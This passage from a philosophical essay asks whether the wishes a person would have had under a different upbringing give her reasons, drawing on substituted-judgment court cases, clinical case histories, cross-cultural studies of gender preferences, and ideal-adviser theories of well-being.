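Four years later, New York's highest court refused to try to answer the question. John Storar was fifty-two, with a mental age of about eighteen months, and had lived in a state institution since he was five. He had terminal bladder cancer and was steadily losing blood, so he needed a transfusion every week or two. He disliked the transfusions, and staff gave him a sedative beforehand. His mother, a seventy-seven-year-old widow who visited him almost every day, asked the staff to stop the transfusions. She believed he would want that because he tried to avoid them. Two lower courts agreed with her.

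In *Eichner v. Dillon* (1981), which also settled Storar's case, the New York Court of Appeals reversed their decision. The court called it unrealistic to try to determine what he would want if he were competent, and quoted an expert witness who had said it was like asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" It instead applied the rule for small children, under which a parent may choose among reasonable treatments but may not refuse one that the child needs to stay alive. With the transfusions, Storar could feed himself, shower and run about.

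The remark about winter is more plausibly read as a point about indeterminacy than as a claim that a John Storar with an adult's mind would not be John Storar. Numerical identity does not require that conclusion, since the same fertilised egg might have developed differently. If we suppose that it snows all summer, we remove most of what we use to tell the seasons apart, and can then call the season whatever we like. Similarly, Storar had wishes about transfusions and cigarette butts, but hardly anything that was true of him bears on what he would have thought about dying if he had been able to think about it.

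The other case was about Joseph Fox, a member of a Catholic religious order. When he was eighty-three, his heart stopped during an operation, and the resulting brain damage left him in a vegetative state on a respirator. In 1976 his community had discussed Karen Quinlan's case, and he had said that he would want none of this "extraordinary business" for himself. He said so again a couple of months before the operation. The court found the evidence of his wishes clear and convincing and allowed his superior to have the respirator removed. The judges noted that they did not need to speculate about what he would want, because he had been discussing exactly the situation he was now in.

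The court also noted that Fox's decision was consistent with a life of unselfish religious devotion. Fox had been in the order for more than sixty-six years, so he must have joined at about seventeen. Nobody in the case asked what he would have wanted if he had not joined. If Anna had a stroke tomorrow, a court following this approach would ask what she had said about respirators and treat her lifelong wish to be no trouble to anyone as evidence of who she was.

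Saikewicz went without treatment, while Storar would have had to continue his transfusions had he not died before the ruling. The two courts held opposite views about counterfactuals, but a judge who considered only how each treatment would affect the patient could have reached both results. Chemotherapy would have made Saikewicz, who was comfortable, very ill for a small chance of a few more months, while the transfusions kept Storar much as he had always been.

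### The tests in use now

Lawyers distinguish two standards for deciding on someone else's behalf. The Australian Law Reform Commission describes a *best interests* standard as an objective test of what would be good for the person, and a *substituted judgment* standard as following what she would have wanted, based for example on her past preferences. Many American states combine them. Under a 2010 New York law, relatives deciding for a hospital patient must follow her wishes, including her religious and moral beliefs, and turn to her best interests only if they cannot find out what those wishes are.

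Massachusetts has kept its own test. The judge must decide what the incompetent person would choose if competent, according to *Medical Treatment Decisions for Children in DCF Custody*, a Committee for Public Counsel Services guide for lawyers who represent children in state care.

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses a best-interests standard, but requires the decision-maker to consider the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person if she had capacity. This counterfactual is modest because it removes the incapacity but leaves the person's beliefs unchanged.

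The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the disability convention, goes further. In its *General comment No. 1* (2014), it tells states to abolish guardianship and any other system in which an appointed person decides for an adult based on her supposed best interests. States should offer support instead, such as a trusted person who helps her decide, or a chance to record her wishes in advance. If nobody can determine what she wants even after significant efforts, the decision should rest on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Scholars dispute whether the convention requires all this, but the committee has kept its position. In 2025 it told North Korea to abolish all forms of substituted decision-making, according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

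The committee has said little about how to find the best interpretation. The legal scholar Paul Skowron warns against treating the "best" interpretation as the "true" one, meaning the one that most accurately matches the person's will. For example, John Storar disliked transfusions but liked the walks he could take after them, so two people who knew him equally well might disagree about what he willed even if neither had missed a fact.

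The committee also asks for protection against undue influence, which it recognises by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between a person and whoever supports her. A sympathetic observer might see none of these signs in the praise Anna's parents gave her when she gave up her turn. In any case, the committee insists that the protection must respect a person's right to make mistakes.

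The law is hardly involved in Anna's case, because she is competent. The New York judges quoted an old ruling that every adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to her own body, and that right does not depend on who taught her what to want. When courts ask what an incapacitated person would want, they imagine her without her incapacity, or before it, but not without her childhood. That may be because they need an answer they can defend with evidence, such as testimony about what Brother Fox said in 1976.

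### Ray, on and off the drug

A doctor can sometimes take a condition away and ask the patient what he wants then. "Witty Ticcy Ray" (*London Review of Books*, 1981), by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, describes such a case. Ray had had Tourette's syndrome, a neurological disorder that causes tics and sudden impulses, since he was four. He was twenty-four when Sacks first saw him, with bursts of violent tics every few seconds, and had lost a dozen jobs because of them. He was also a brilliant weekend jazz drummer who could turn a tic into a wild improvisation.

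Sacks tried Ray on haloperidol, a drug that counteracts the brain chemical dopamine. Ray came back a week later with a black eye and a broken nose. He liked to dart in and out of revolving doors, and the drug had spoilt his timing. He also told Sacks, "I consist of tics," and said there would be nothing left if Sacks took them away. He could not imagine life without Tourette's and was not sure he would care for it.

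For three months the two men met every week and tried to imagine that life. Then Ray took the same tiny dose again, and this time the tics stopped without serious ill effects. Nine years later he had a stable marriage, a child and a responsible job on Wall Street. But he had become slower and less playful, and he was merely competent on the drums, which mattered to him a great deal. So for the past three years he had taken the drug from Monday to Friday and gone without it at weekends.

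At different times, Ray doubted that he wanted to lose his Tourette's, was glad to be free of it, and settled on having it two days a week. The later wishes don't show what he would have wanted if he had never been ill. A Ray without Tourette's would never have felt those surges at the drums, so he could not miss them, and he might have played another instrument or none. Ray himself saw that he had not become such a person. He said that Tourette's forced him into levity and the drug forced him into gravity. He contrasted both with a state he had never been in, that of other people, who had all their feelings available as the occasion required.

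The story is still relevant to premise 1. At twenty-four, Ray was judging a life he had not tried, and when he tried it he liked much of it. He had depended on the condition for his jobs, jokes and music, which made it hard to test his wish to keep it. But his doctor may have influenced the result. Sacks believed that Ray had healthy potentials hidden beneath his illness, and spent three months helping him find them. Another doctor might have helped him pursue a career in drumming instead.

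It is also unclear how much of this happened. In December 2025 the journalist Rachel Aviv reported in the *New Yorker* on Sacks's private journals. According to Nautilus' *The Confabulations of Oliver Sacks*, the journals suggest that he invented parts of his patients' stories and sometimes gave them experiences of his own. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes the inventions as going well beyond what he needed to hide people's identities. Ray's story can still show how a man's wishes might change when his tics stop, but it would be unwise to use it as evidence of how they do change.

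### Tess, and patients with anorexia

In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient closer to Anna. Tess was the eldest of ten children in a poor family. Her father died when she was twelve, her mother sank into depression, and Tess brought up the younger children. As an adult she did well in business, looked after everyone, and had a series of unhappy affairs. When Kramer met her she was depressed and attached to a married man.

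Kramer's patient Tess recovered on Prozac, and she also changed in other ways. She lost interest in the married man she had been seeing and went out with several other men, no longer felt specially responsible for wounded people, and moved to a town farther from her mother than she had ever lived. About eight months after Kramer took her off the drug, she told him that she was slipping and said, "I'm not myself." Kramer wondered who she had been in all the years before Prozac, if the woman on the drug was the real Tess.

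Prozac does not give anyone a different childhood, so Tess's change on the drug does not show who she would have been with a different one, or that a helper could uncover who Anna would have been. Tess still remembered raising her brothers and sisters, and part of her pleasure in having fewer burdens must have come from having had so many. With healthy parents, she might have found a free weekend unremarkable, or might have been someone who fills it with other people's troubles. And if feeling like oneself shows which wishes are really one's own, Anna, who feels entirely like herself, would have to keep her ideal. Tess's is also a single case, known only from her own doctor.

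Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten young patients with anorexia nervosa, an illness in which people starve themselves and often value being thin above almost anything else. They asked one patient to suppose that someone could make the anorexia vanish with a magic wand. She said that she couldn't, because it was part of her now and had been her identity. *Anorexia Nervosa and the Language of Authenticity* (Hope, Tan and colleagues, 2011) later reported on interviews with 29 women who had the illness or had had it. Many of them distinguished a real self from the anorexia, but they disagreed about where one ended and the other began. Some described the illness as an intruder that had taken them over, while others felt that it was at least partly who they were.

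If a woman says during treatment that the anorexia is not really her, a doctor has some reason to think that part of her wants help, even while she refuses food. That helps the doctor understand her present wishes, but it does not show what she would be like if she had never fallen ill. Many clinics also encourage patients to talk about the illness as something separate from themselves, so some may have learned in treatment which self to call real. Even a woman who has recovered differs from the person she would have been without the illness, because she knows things about hunger and hospitals that she would not otherwise know, and she has arranged her life partly to avoid falling ill again.

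Unlike someone who never had the condition, all these patients can compare life with it and life without it. A recovered patient is therefore a better witness on some questions, such as whether the condition made her miserable, but she is the wrong witness for premise 4. Her later wishes grew out of having the condition and then losing it, and the scenario was supposed to leave out both.

### Gender differences across countries

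Nobody can raise Anna again, but many women have grown up in societies that treated women better or worse than hers did. If equality made women's wishes more like men's, a helper might take the remaining differences as a rough measure of patriarchy's effect on women's wishes.

In the largest study, by contrast, women's and men's preferences differed more in richer and more gender-equal countries. Armin Falk and Johannes Hermle (2018), in *Relationship of gender differences in preferences to economic development and gender equality*, used a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries that measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and readiness to return favours and to punish unfairness. They combined the differences between women and men in each country into one index. The index rose with national income per head (a correlation of about 0.67) and with gender equality (about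 0.56), and each relationship persisted when they controlled for the other.

One suggestion is that when both sexes have resources and independence, they are freer to express preferences that were different all along. This is close to what Knowles called the natural trajectory claim, that people left alone would develop in a certain direction. If the suggestion is right, a free Anna might exceed men in caring for others by a wider margin than women in unequal countries do.

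The correlations do not establish that explanation. In *Gender stereotypes can explain the gender-equality paradox*, Thomas Breda and colleagues (2020) found that the stereotype that mathematics is not for girls is stronger in richer, more egalitarian countries. Such countries may have norms of their own that push the sexes apart. In *Simpson's gender-equality paradox*, Mathias Berggren and Robin Bergh (2025) object that neighbouring countries with a shared culture are not independent pieces of evidence, and argue that the pattern largely reflects differences between whole blocs of countries, such as the West and the rest.

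The answer also depends on which trait is studied. In *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox* (2024), Agneta Herlitz and colleagues reviewed 54 articles and reanalysed 27 large studies and meta-analyses. Where living conditions were better, sex differences in personality and negative emotions were larger, but differences in mathematics, sexual behaviour and partner preferences were smaller. A helper would therefore be wrong to expect equality either to shrink every difference or to enlarge every one. No one measured Anna's wish to have no needs. The altruism questions in Falk and Hermle's survey were about giving to good causes, which a woman can do without believing that she deserves no evening to herself.

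### Smaller comparisons

In *Gender Differences in Competition* (2009), Uri Gneezy, Kenneth Leonard and John List compared the Maasai of Tanzania, who are strongly patriarchal, with the Khasi of north-east India, among whom property passes through the female line. About 150 villagers from the two societies threw tennis balls into a bucket. Beforehand, each chose either a fixed payment for every success or a competition that paid three times as much per success if they beat an unseen opponent and nothing if they lost. Among the Maasai, 50% of men and 26% of women chose to compete, compared with 39% of men and 54% of women among the Khasi.

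This is good evidence that the usual gap, in which men are keener to compete than women, does not appear in every society. But it comes from one task in two small samples, and the Khasi differ from the Maasai in religion, farming and much else. The Khasi also have gender roles, since men have traditionally held political office. A Maasai woman's Khasi counterpart belongs to scenario C or D, because she has a different language and different neighbours.

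Germany offers a comparison in which fewer things differ. After 1945 the communist East drew women into higher education and full-time jobs, while the West long encouraged wives to stay at home. In *Politico-economic Regimes and Attitudes*, Pamela Campa and Michel Serafinelli (2019) compared people who had lived near the old border, on either side. The East German women had more positive attitudes to work. This resembles the last step of a scenario like D, in which a change in laws and jobs changes what the next generation wants.

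But Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann pointed out in 2020 that more women went out to work in the East than in the West even before the war, and that about a fifth of East Germans left for the West before the Wall went up. Some of the difference between East and West German women therefore came from prewar differences and from who stayed in the East.

Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli's *Culture: An Empirical Investigation of Beliefs, Work, and Fertility* (2009) compares American-born women whose parents came from different countries. The women worked more if more women had worked in their parents' country of origin, and had more children if families there had been larger. Since they all grew up under American laws, what their families and neighbours passed on probably accounts for part of this. This suggests that a change like scenario B in one household could make a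 real difference to what a daughter later wants.

### From an average to one woman

These studies support some predictions about groups, such as that more women will probably want careers if a government opens colleges and jobs to them. They are much less useful for predicting what any one woman would want, partly because individuals differ much more than the averages do. In the worldwide survey that Falk and Hermle used, women scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher than men on altruism. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman is more altruistic than a randomly chosen man about 53 times in 100. Even if the gap were three times as wide, it would be 58 times in 100.

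The deeper difficulty remains even if an experiment works perfectly. Suppose the Maasai and Khasi women differ only in their upbringing, so that 26% of any group of women would choose to compete after a Maasai childhood and 54% of the same group after a Khasi one. We still could not tell from these percentages whether a particular Maasai woman who declined to compete would have competed if the Khasi had raised her.

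In a group of 100 such women, 74 decline after a Maasai childhood and 54 compete after a Khasi one. There are two extreme ways to fit these numbers together:

1. The 26 who compete after a Maasai childhood also compete after a Khasi one. Then the other 28 Khasi competitors come from the 74 who declined, and the chance for our woman is 28/74, or about 38%.
2. None of those 26 competes after a Khasi childhood. Then all 54 Khasi competitors come from the 74, and her chance is 54/74, or about 73%.

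Both extremes, and every case between them, would produce exactly the percentages that the experimenters found. More participants would make the 26% and the 54% more precise, but would not show which women would have chosen differently with another upbringing, because that would require observing the same woman growing up under both sets of conditions.

The range narrows when a change affects nearly everybody. Nussbaum described women in Andhra Pradesh who came to want clean water once they knew about it, and theirs may be such a case. Suppose that 10% of women in a village wanted it before the programme and 95% would want it afterwards. At least 85 of the 90 women in every 100 who did not want it at first would then have to change their minds, so the chance that any one of them would do so is at least 94%. A helper could tell her with some confidence that she would want it.

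Anna's wish to spend her life caring for relatives is unlikely to work like that. Even in rich and fairly equal countries, some women have this wish and others do not, so the averages would probably give only a wide range for her chance of keeping it.

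## Why a counterfactual self's wishes should count

Suppose these difficulties were resolved, so that there is one right childhood to consult, the woman who had it is Anna, and her wishes are definite. At forty this other Anna is a land surveyor who has never nursed anybody or been inside a refuge. She keeps her evenings for herself and would hate to lose them. When the helper tells Anna all this, Anna is glad for her other self but sees no reason to want the same things.

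Premise 5 implies that Anna has missed something, because the other woman's wishes give Anna, and anyone acting for her, a reason. The best-developed explanation of how those wishes could do so comes from *ideal adviser* theories of well-being, which hold that what is good for a person is determined by what an improved version of her would want for her.

### An adviser with better information

The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the passage in which Peter Railton proposed his theory of a person's good in 1986. Railton imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full knowledge of his character, history and circumstances. This idealized person, A+, makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts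 of the Good* (1995), Rosati named this theory and related ones in Sidgwick, Rawls and Brandt "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

Small cases show why we would consult A+. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, although they are incompatible and the marriage would fail, and a man who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Neither person's present desires are a good guide to what would benefit them.

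The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires *make* things good should want to correct them. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time and the watch may show the wrong one. If the time were whatever the watch showed, no reading could be wrong and a new battery would be pointless. Enoch suspects that philosophers who correct people's desires choose the corrections that produce the answers they already think are right.

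Sobel replies that the correction aims at accuracy about the option, not about its value. There is a fact about what the marriage would be like from day to day, and the woman who wants it actually wants a different marriage, which is not on offer. He compares the correction to an ice cream taste test in which people cleanse their palates between flavours, arrive equally hungry and taste the flavours in varying orders. These steps are meant to help people taste each flavour as it is, and the testers need no opinion about which one anyone ought to prefer.

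This is a good reason to give Anna information, but not obviously a reason to give her a different childhood. The other Anna knows what a free evening is like, so Anna might do well to listen to her about that. But she has never sat up with a dying aunt, or seen a woman at the refuge sleep through the night for the first time in years. By Sobel's standard, the other Anna's indifference to such work is as uninformed as the wish for the doomed marriage.

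The helper could inform the other Anna as well. Then there would be two fully informed women who might still disagree because they have different desires. Railton's method avoids this by starting from the actual person. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, thinks much of the method's appeal is that it perfects our knowledge and leaves our motivational nature intact. A different childhood changes a person's motivational nature and doesn't necessarily improve their knowledge.

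Railton also wants a person's good not to be "intolerably alienating" to her. Sobel thinks a theory passes this test if the person's own desires would respond once she understood her options. A parent who offers a child snails and says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. A parent who says "you would like it if we had brought you up in France" may be right, but has given the child no reason to eat the snails.

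The best argument for counting the other Anna's wishes is that Anna's own sense of what she wants is damaged. A taster who has burnt his tongue should wait for it to heal, because what he would say then is better evidence of what he likes than what he says now. Anna has learned to treat her own unhappiness as a failing, so perhaps the other Anna is just Anna with the damage healed. The comparison seems roughly right for the man whose depression began at thirteen, since he had tastes of his own before the illness dulled them. The other Anna, however, has also spent forty years acquiring tastes in a different life. The comparison therefore supports helping Anna notice when she is miserable and then asking her what she wants, but not letting someone else answer for her. A helper who prefers the surveyor's answer because it sounds healthier is open to Enoch's complaint about the watch.

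### Wishes that disappear with the condition

Every attempt to infer a person's reasons from an imagined version of her faces a further problem, which Shope (1978) called the conditional fallacy in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. A philosopher commits it by explaining a claim by saying what would happen if a certain condition held, while overlooking that bringing about the condition would change whether the claim is true. Shope found the fallacy in Rawls's definition of "good", among other places.

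Someone who wants to see a film has a good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of him would not want to, because he would already know. If he has reason to do only what his informed self would be moved to do, he has no reason to check the times. This example comes from a forum post on extrapolated volition co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88 (2013). Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, discusses the same difficulty about gathering information in general.

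In 1999 Robert Johnson described the conditional fallacy more broadly, saying that the imagined condition may be incompatible with the result the explanation requires. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, quotes Johnson and gives an example. Ms. Introvert gets lonely if she goes too long without talking to anyone, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks. She has seen nobody for a very long time and an old friend is in town, so she plainly has a reason to call. But after a conversation with a wise adviser, she would want to be left alone, because that conversation would have exhausted her.

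Imagining a person without a formative condition can also remove the wishes that respond to it. Anna has reason to get rid of the shame she feels when she sits down while someone else is working, and perhaps to warn her niece about the family's lessons. Had the family never taught those lessons, she would want to do neither, because she would have no shame and her niece would need no warning. A woman who has recovered from anorexia has reason to eat regular meals even when she isn't hungry, but had she never been ill, she could skip lunch without worrying about it. The most troubling cases are political. The Black American woman born in 1985 may want to campaign against the lender that turned her parents away. Had the lender treated them fairly, she would have nothing to campaign about. A helper who concluded from this that she doesn't really want to campaign would be treating the absence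 of a wrong in an imagined world as a reason to tolerate it in the real one.

Many people who have suffered an injustice also want to stand by others who are suffering from it, and they often count this solidarity among the best things in their lives. It would be perverse to discount their wish because they would not have had it without suffering the injustice themselves.

The usual repair is already in Railton's formula, which asks what A+ would want *for* A. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (2016) explains the difference between following a rational person's example and taking their advice, using a squash player in a case Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. After a humiliating defeat, she is so angry that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands, but if the actual player walks over, she will hit her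 opponent. It is therefore a mistake for her to copy the rational player, who could still advise her to leave the court and calm down.

If the other Anna advises on the refuge in this way, she may well want Anna to stay. She has no wish to work there herself, but she knows that Anna is good at the work, that the women trust Anna and that most of Anna's friends are there. The reasons that disappeared also return, because as an adviser she can want Anna to lose the shame and warn the niece, and can want the other woman to fight the lender.

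The adviser still has to know how much of Anna to accept as given. Tubert answers that the adviser must accept the desires that do not depend on other desires. A wish to catch a particular bus depends on a wish to go to the beach and a belief that the bus goes there, so the adviser can dismiss it if the belief is false. The wish to go to the beach may not depend on any other desire, in which case the adviser has to accept it.

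This way of sorting desires makes sense for Anna's refuge work. If she goes only because she cares about the women, the adviser should look for ways to help her go. If she goes because she believes she is worth something only while she is useful, the wish rests on a false belief and the adviser can set it aside. But Anna's ideal of having no needs, which she absorbed before she could reason, also seems to depend on no other desire. By Tubert's rule, the other Anna would have to accept it too, and advise Anna on how to want even less for herself.

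Tubert was describing how a person reasons soundly from her own desires, so keeping Anna's ideal is not a flaw in her account. A helper who wants the ideal gone needs an adviser who is allowed to reject it, and the other Anna would reject it because she doesn't share it. An equally well-informed Anna from a strict religious household might share it, and would then tell Anna to try harder. Allowing the adviser to reject the ideal restores the reasons that the imagined change had removed, but it makes Anna's good depend on the adviser's own values.

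It may have a second drawback. Sušnik defends the view that a person's reasons depend on what could motivate her, and notes that philosophers who revise the view to avoid the fallacy have trouble explaining how reasons account for what people do. If Anna stays at the refuge for the rest of her life, the wishes of a surveyor will not help explain why. In 2014 Kate Manne proposed keeping the connection between reasons and action by having the adviser actually reason with the person until she is motivated. Hyun's introvert was an objection to that proposal. Anna is another difficult case for it, because she tends to give way to whoever is in the room and would probably leave any conversation wanting what the adviser wanted.

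### Whether Anna should listen

Rosati doubts that even a person's fully informed self has authority over her. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, describes a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her fully informed self must be able to sympathize with them. If the person herself lacks that sympathy, she may not care what her informed self wants for her, any more than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of him is obsessed with it. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about.

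Rosati directed this at advisers who differ from the actual person only because they know more. If information alone can make an adviser a stranger to the actual person, forty years of a different life should make the adviser even more of one. The chocolate case also exactly parallels "Good for her".

But a principle that ties Anna's good to what she cares about has an unwelcome side, because one thing she cares about is having no good of her own. Rosati makes a related argument that Railton's kind of theory identifies a person with her current motives and so cannot handle questions about what sort of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by proposing that we count a person's ideals among her motives. This works well for someone whose ideals are better than her impulses, but it gives Anna's adviser one more reason to side with her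 ideal against her resentment.

Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted for them. Perhaps it is, but the answer would do little to show whether those wishes should count. Anna might do whatever the other Anna recommended simply because her upbringing taught her to oblige people. Her obedience then wouldn't show that the other Anna had any right to it.

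Rosati's other objection is that nobody could do the adviser's job. It is easy to compare peach ice cream with licorice because eating one doesn't change the palate that judges the other. But choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to have. Appreciating each life fully requires its own kind of character. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality would remain to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such a person is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

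Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. In one of his examples, an adviser has to compare all the first kisses a person might have had. After several, the adviser can no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would. Sobel considered giving the adviser amnesia after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. He objected that remembering a life from a very different point of view is not the same as living it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. He also thought that an adviser who had known perfection might see an ordinary life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes Sobel's suggestion that the limits we remove from the adviser help shape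 our capacity to value things at all.

In 2009 Sobel still thought theories of informed desire were the most plausible available, though he called these criticisms serious and said he was not trying to answer them. Others have tried. *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's 1994 argument, objects that the argument demands an adviser who never errs, which is more than anyone expects of other moral theories. According to the outline, Beaulieu holds that one adviser with a good enough memory could appreciate very different outlooks. A commenter on the outline proposes that if well-informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives to recommend, the lives may not be comparable.

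These replies may work for an adviser who examines many lives, but the other Anna has lived only one, as Anna has. John Stuart Mill held that the people to ask about two pleasures are those who know both, and by that test neither woman can judge between the lives. If the helper gives the other Anna vivid knowledge of the actual Anna's forty years, including what it is like to be ashamed of wanting to sit down, she may qualify, but she will no longer be untouched by that upbringing. Without such knowledge, the two women are in the same position. The surveyor pities the carer, the carer finds the surveyor a little cold, and only our judgment that Anna's parents did something wrong favours the surveyor.

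### When information is not enough

Railton's adviser is Anna herself with the facts. Susan Babbitt argues that for deeply oppressed people such an adviser is not enough, which is a reason to keep the other Anna. Babbitt accepts part of the liberal view that a choice is autonomous if the person has full information, reasons well and vividly grasps the consequences. This view respects individuals without implying that whatever they choose is good for them. But she thinks oppression can form people's preferences so that they deny or play down their own interest in flourishing. Better information will not correct this if the cause is that a person lacks the sense of self that full flourishing would require.

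Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, from a 1973 paper on servility, is the sort of person Babbitt has in mind. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves whenever his job requires it, and believes that serving her family is a woman's proper role, and she is not unhappy. If we told her everything about other marriages, she might find it interesting and go on as before. Anna, who would give away any free evening, is similar. She would understand the information, but she does not count her own pleasure as a reason.

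This is a strong argument against relying on information alone, and it explains why people appeal to a different childhood. But Babbitt thinks the person needs a change in her sense of herself, and that can happen to the actual person. Vasanti came to see herself as someone the police ought to protect. She remembers the marriage, so she can say what was wrong and what was right in her earlier view. If Anna changed in that way after some years with women who took her tiredness seriously, her new wishes would have a claim on her because they would be hers. The other Anna's wishes lack this claim, however much better her sense of self may be.

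Babbitt's argument leaves a helper with a dangerous amount of freedom. Any missionary can say that people will see the truth after a change of heart, and a cult can produce such a change. To distinguish Vasanti's change from a cult's, Babbitt needs a view of what flourishing is, and she accepts that some interests are objective. But a helper who has such a view can apply it to Anna directly, as with the theory of justice that premise 1 seemed to need.

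### What the other Anna's wish adds

This suggests that the other Anna's wish may add no reason of its own. Enoch raised that worry about hypothetical consent, the consent someone would have given in other conditions. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. People say doctors may give it because she would have agreed. One objection, close to Waldron's about property, is that a choice nobody made lacks the authority of a real one.

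Enoch also sets out an argument that consent which nobody gave drops out of the justification. Put in terms of Anna's evenings, it goes like this:

1. Anna has a reason to take some evenings off because the other Anna would want her to.
2. The other Anna would want her to because decades without rest wear a person out.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, the first holds because of the third.
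4. So Anna has a reason to take some evenings off because decades without rest wear a person out.

One can say step 4 to Anna without mentioning a surveyor. The argument is weaker where the underlying consideration is a mere motive and not a good reason. The other Anna may want evenings off because she likes to watch the boxing, but this gives Anna no reason unless she likes boxing too. So the other woman's wish rests either on something that would matter for Anna anyway or on something peculiar to the other woman, and either way the mere fact that the wish exists gives Anna no reason.

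The other Anna might still be useful as evidence. Enoch points out that someone can ask "What would Jesus do?" without thinking that an act is right because Jesus would do it. If a helper could consult a woman very like Anna who had never learned to ignore her own tiredness, her opinion of Anna's week would be worth hearing. But a sensible friend's opinion would be worth hearing too, and the helper can actually ask a friend.

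Enoch himself concludes that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. He distinguishes sovereignty over one's life, which requires actually deciding, from living in a way that is not alien to one's deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can matter for the second when it reflects commitments that are central to the person. If the unconscious patient belongs to a faith that forbids transfusions, it matters that she would refuse one, even if her doctor thinks the faith is mistaken. This defence does not support premise 5. The deep commitments behind the other Anna's wishes belong to the other Anna, and treating Anna according to them would clearly be alien to Anna's own. The defence applies better to the man with depression, because at twelve he may actually have had some of the commitments his healthy self would have.

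### Being glad of the life one has

Anna could also object that she is glad of her life. Robert Adams, whose doubts about middle knowledge bore on premise 4, discussed this kind of gladness in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil* (1979). One of his examples was Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing to illness at nineteen months. Without the illness, she would have had different friends, work and memories, and perhaps a happier life. Adams thought she could still reasonably prefer the life she had. People who love their lives mostly love particular people and projects in them, so a happier life without hers would hardly have given her more of what she wanted.

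R. Jay Wallace took this further in *The View from Here* (2013). A teenage girl decides to have a child when she is far too young to give it a good start. Years later she loves her son and cannot wish that she had waited, because then he would not exist, but the decision was still a bad one. Wallace thinks that affirming something unconditionally commits us to affirming whatever it could not have existed without. This is uncomfortable, since many good lives depend on terrible histories. Anna's friendships at the refuge would not exist if the women there had not suffered violence. The commitment may not extend that far, because people can usually be glad of a friendship and sorry about how it began. Even on Wallace's view, Anna can affirm her life without thinking that her parents were right.

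In a 2009 paper, Elizabeth Harman argued that the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it" can mislead people. Parents might decline to cure a baby's deafness on the ground that he will grow up to value his life as a deaf person and be glad they left him alone. He may well be glad, and reasonably so, but that does not show that they chose rightly. Likewise, Anna's parents cannot defend themselves by pointing out that she is grateful.

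Harman's point also counts against a helper who proposes to remake Anna without her agreement because she will thank him later. She probably would, but people become attached to whatever lives they end up with. The other Anna prefers surveying for much the same reason that Anna prefers the refuge, because it is her life, so her preference is hardly an impartial verdict on both lives. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* goes further, concluding that how you would have felt about a life had you never led it is irrelevant to how good that life is for you. What counts is how you feel about it while you are leading it. That seems right as a reply to the surveyor, but on its own it would make Anna's upbringing look better than it was, since a life in which a woman has learned not to complain would count as good because she doesn't complain.

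Disability is close to a real test of whether people without a condition judge well for those who have it. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, reports growing evidence that disabled people rate their welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Many refuse cures, while non-disabled people often regard disability as one of the worst things that could happen to them. So the counterfactual self of a woman born deaf would quite probably pity her, much as Sobel feared his perfect adviser would pity him, and the woman would think the pity misplaced.

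Elizabeth Barnes, in *The Minority Body* (2016), rejects the claim that disabled people's contentment is an adaptive preference. She holds that being disabled makes a person different but does not in itself make her worse off, and that anyone who discounts disabled people's testimony as adapted has already assumed that it does. Begon quotes her warning that misapplied models of adaptive preference can "entrench pre-existing biases". Many of the disabled people Barnes cites also pass the test that Anna fails. They complain about stairs, employers and pain, so their contentment with their bodies does not come from an inability to notice when things go badly.

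Begon thinks the idea of adaptive preferences is still worth keeping, as long as we specify what a preference is a poor guide to. Someone can be a reliable judge of her own well-being and an unreliable judge of what others owe her, or the reverse. A contented wheelchair user may be right about her life but wrong to think it fair that she has to enter the library through the kitchen. Anna may know that the refuge is good for her but not that her brother should be taking his turn with their relatives. A helper can argue with her about the brother without claiming to know better than she does what makes her happy.

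Terlazzo argues that an adaptive preference can be bad for someone early in life and good for her later, and that this holds on all the most widely defended theories of well-being. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change what a person values as well as what she knows. If she is right, the other Anna's wishes might bear on what the actual Anna's parents should have made possible for her at five, and therefore on what they did wrong. But those wishes would not be advice for the actual Anna at forty, because the years since have already changed her.

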